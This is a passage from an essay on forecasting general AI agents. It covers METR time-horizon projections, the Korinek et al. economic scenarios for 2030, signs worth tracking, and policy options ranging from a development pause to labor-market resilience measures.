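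Such projections can go out of date quickly. On January 14, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. By March 5, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra had raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The horizon measured in November was about a working week, or 40 hours, which is between the two forecasts. At the current pace, going from 40 hours to 100 would take nearly five months, past the end of 2026, so the revised forecast now looks too high. The comparison is loose because METR had added more open-ended tasks by November.

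Cotra also gives a reason why the horizon might stop being a useful measure. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide because each action depends on the last, but people can split a month-long software project into pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, manager agents might split a project of any size among them. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months. But Cotra also notes, on their blog Planned Obsolescence, that AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than a human team would. If splitting projects did work, long ones could become possible quite suddenly, once agents learned to manage one another.

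#### Economic scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September paper from the Anthropic Institute, comes closest to separating ability from use. It describes three paths for the American economy to 2030 and attaches no probabilities to them. Its parameters include the share of tasks that AI affects and the share of individual instances of those tasks, such as one contract review, for which people use AI.

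| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use within those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI (the product) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Annual GDP growth | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Ability and use can vary separately. With the extreme scenario's ability and the modest scenario's use, people would do 10% of all work with AI. With modest ability and extreme use, they would do 12%. An economist who measured only the share of work done with AI could hardly distinguish very capable agents that firms were slow to adopt from limited tools that had spread everywhere.

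Even the ability parameter partly reflects adoption, because its 2026 value comes from tasks for which people already use Claude at work. A dependable agent that nobody had tried would not raise it. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anton Korinek makes the related point that AI, however amazing, has no economic effect if nobody uses it.

Korinek and colleagues also leave out some ways AI research could speed itself up, so their model can't produce the explosion that Lifland and colleagues expect. In the model, physical tasks hold research back, and faster innovation raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030. They say this estimate is probably a lower bound.

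They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August about what AI could do as well as a skilled professional. One question was whether AI could run a small online business with no employees, which is close to asking about a general agent. Nineteen percent said it already could, 52% said it would be able to by 2030, and 32% said it never would.

### Signs worth tracking

| Sign | View it would support |
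|---|---|
| An agent does nearly as well on unfamiliar office software as on software it practiced with | Integration is a short step |
| A new model finishes far more whole jobs, although its separate skills have hardly improved | Integration is a short step |
| Developers still have to build a separate training environment for each kind of job | Agents wait for complements |
| People with no employer to persuade still can't hand over travel booking or shopping | Agents wait for complements, because integration itself is slow |
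| Agents work well for individuals, but firms' procedures hardly change for years | Agents wait for complements, but only because adoption is slow |
| On equal budgets, teams of specialized agents beat the best single agent at new kinds of work | General ability comes as services |
| AI builds, tests and maintains a service for a new kind of work without engineers | General ability comes as services |

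Testers should measure the second sign by error rates, because a tiny rise in accuracy per step can let an agent finish far more long jobs. This would look like a large gain in integration, even though the progress would be in a component.

Tests of judgment are also worth watching, because poor judgment seems to explain many of the failures in office work. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable results. If models also matched experts on work without a clear score, judgment, a major missing component, might be close to ready, and the integration lag could begin.

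National statistics give poor early warning. Korinek and colleagues find that today's muted effects on the labor market fit both their modest scenario and the beginning of a much more extreme one. Almost all the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing. Other economic shocks could obscure the early signals, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

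### Preparing for a threshold or for gradual spread

Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development before the threshold, ideally across the whole industry, followed by an international agreement. They think companies aren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe.

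People who expect AI to spread slowly, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, put more weight on resilience, which means strengthening institutions so they can absorb harm and adapt as it appears. Anthropic has proposed something similar for the labor market, with tiers of policies and a decision at each stage about whether the next tier is necessary. The plan starts with better economic measurement, a government unit to analyze the data, and unemployment insurance that is faster and easier to get, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. If AI displaced workers faster than the economy could adjust, Anthropic would conditionally support slowing down.

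A trigger based on unemployment suits that purpose, because unemployment is the harm the policy is meant to limit. It would be a bad trigger for controlling AI research inside a company. An automated researcher could work there for months without anyone outside the company losing a job, and no labor survey would detect it. A government would need other information, such as how much research the company had automated and which models it was using internally.

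If a safeguard takes a year to set up and officials start now, the single missing invention has a 39% chance of arriving before the safeguard is ready. The four-stage engineering project has a 14% chance of being finished by then, although both take two years on average. If officials wait for a clear sign before they start, they may not see one before the invention arrives.

Acting early also has drawbacks. If general agents are twenty years away because each field needs its own complements, a long pause now would delay useful products and the practical experience that makes them reliable. But much of the resilience work is worth doing whenever general agents arrive. Faster unemployment insurance would help workers in an ordinary recession, and better statistics on AI use would help in every scenario. A pause is much harder to justify without a view on how near the threshold is, and much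 of the evidence on that is inside AI companies.
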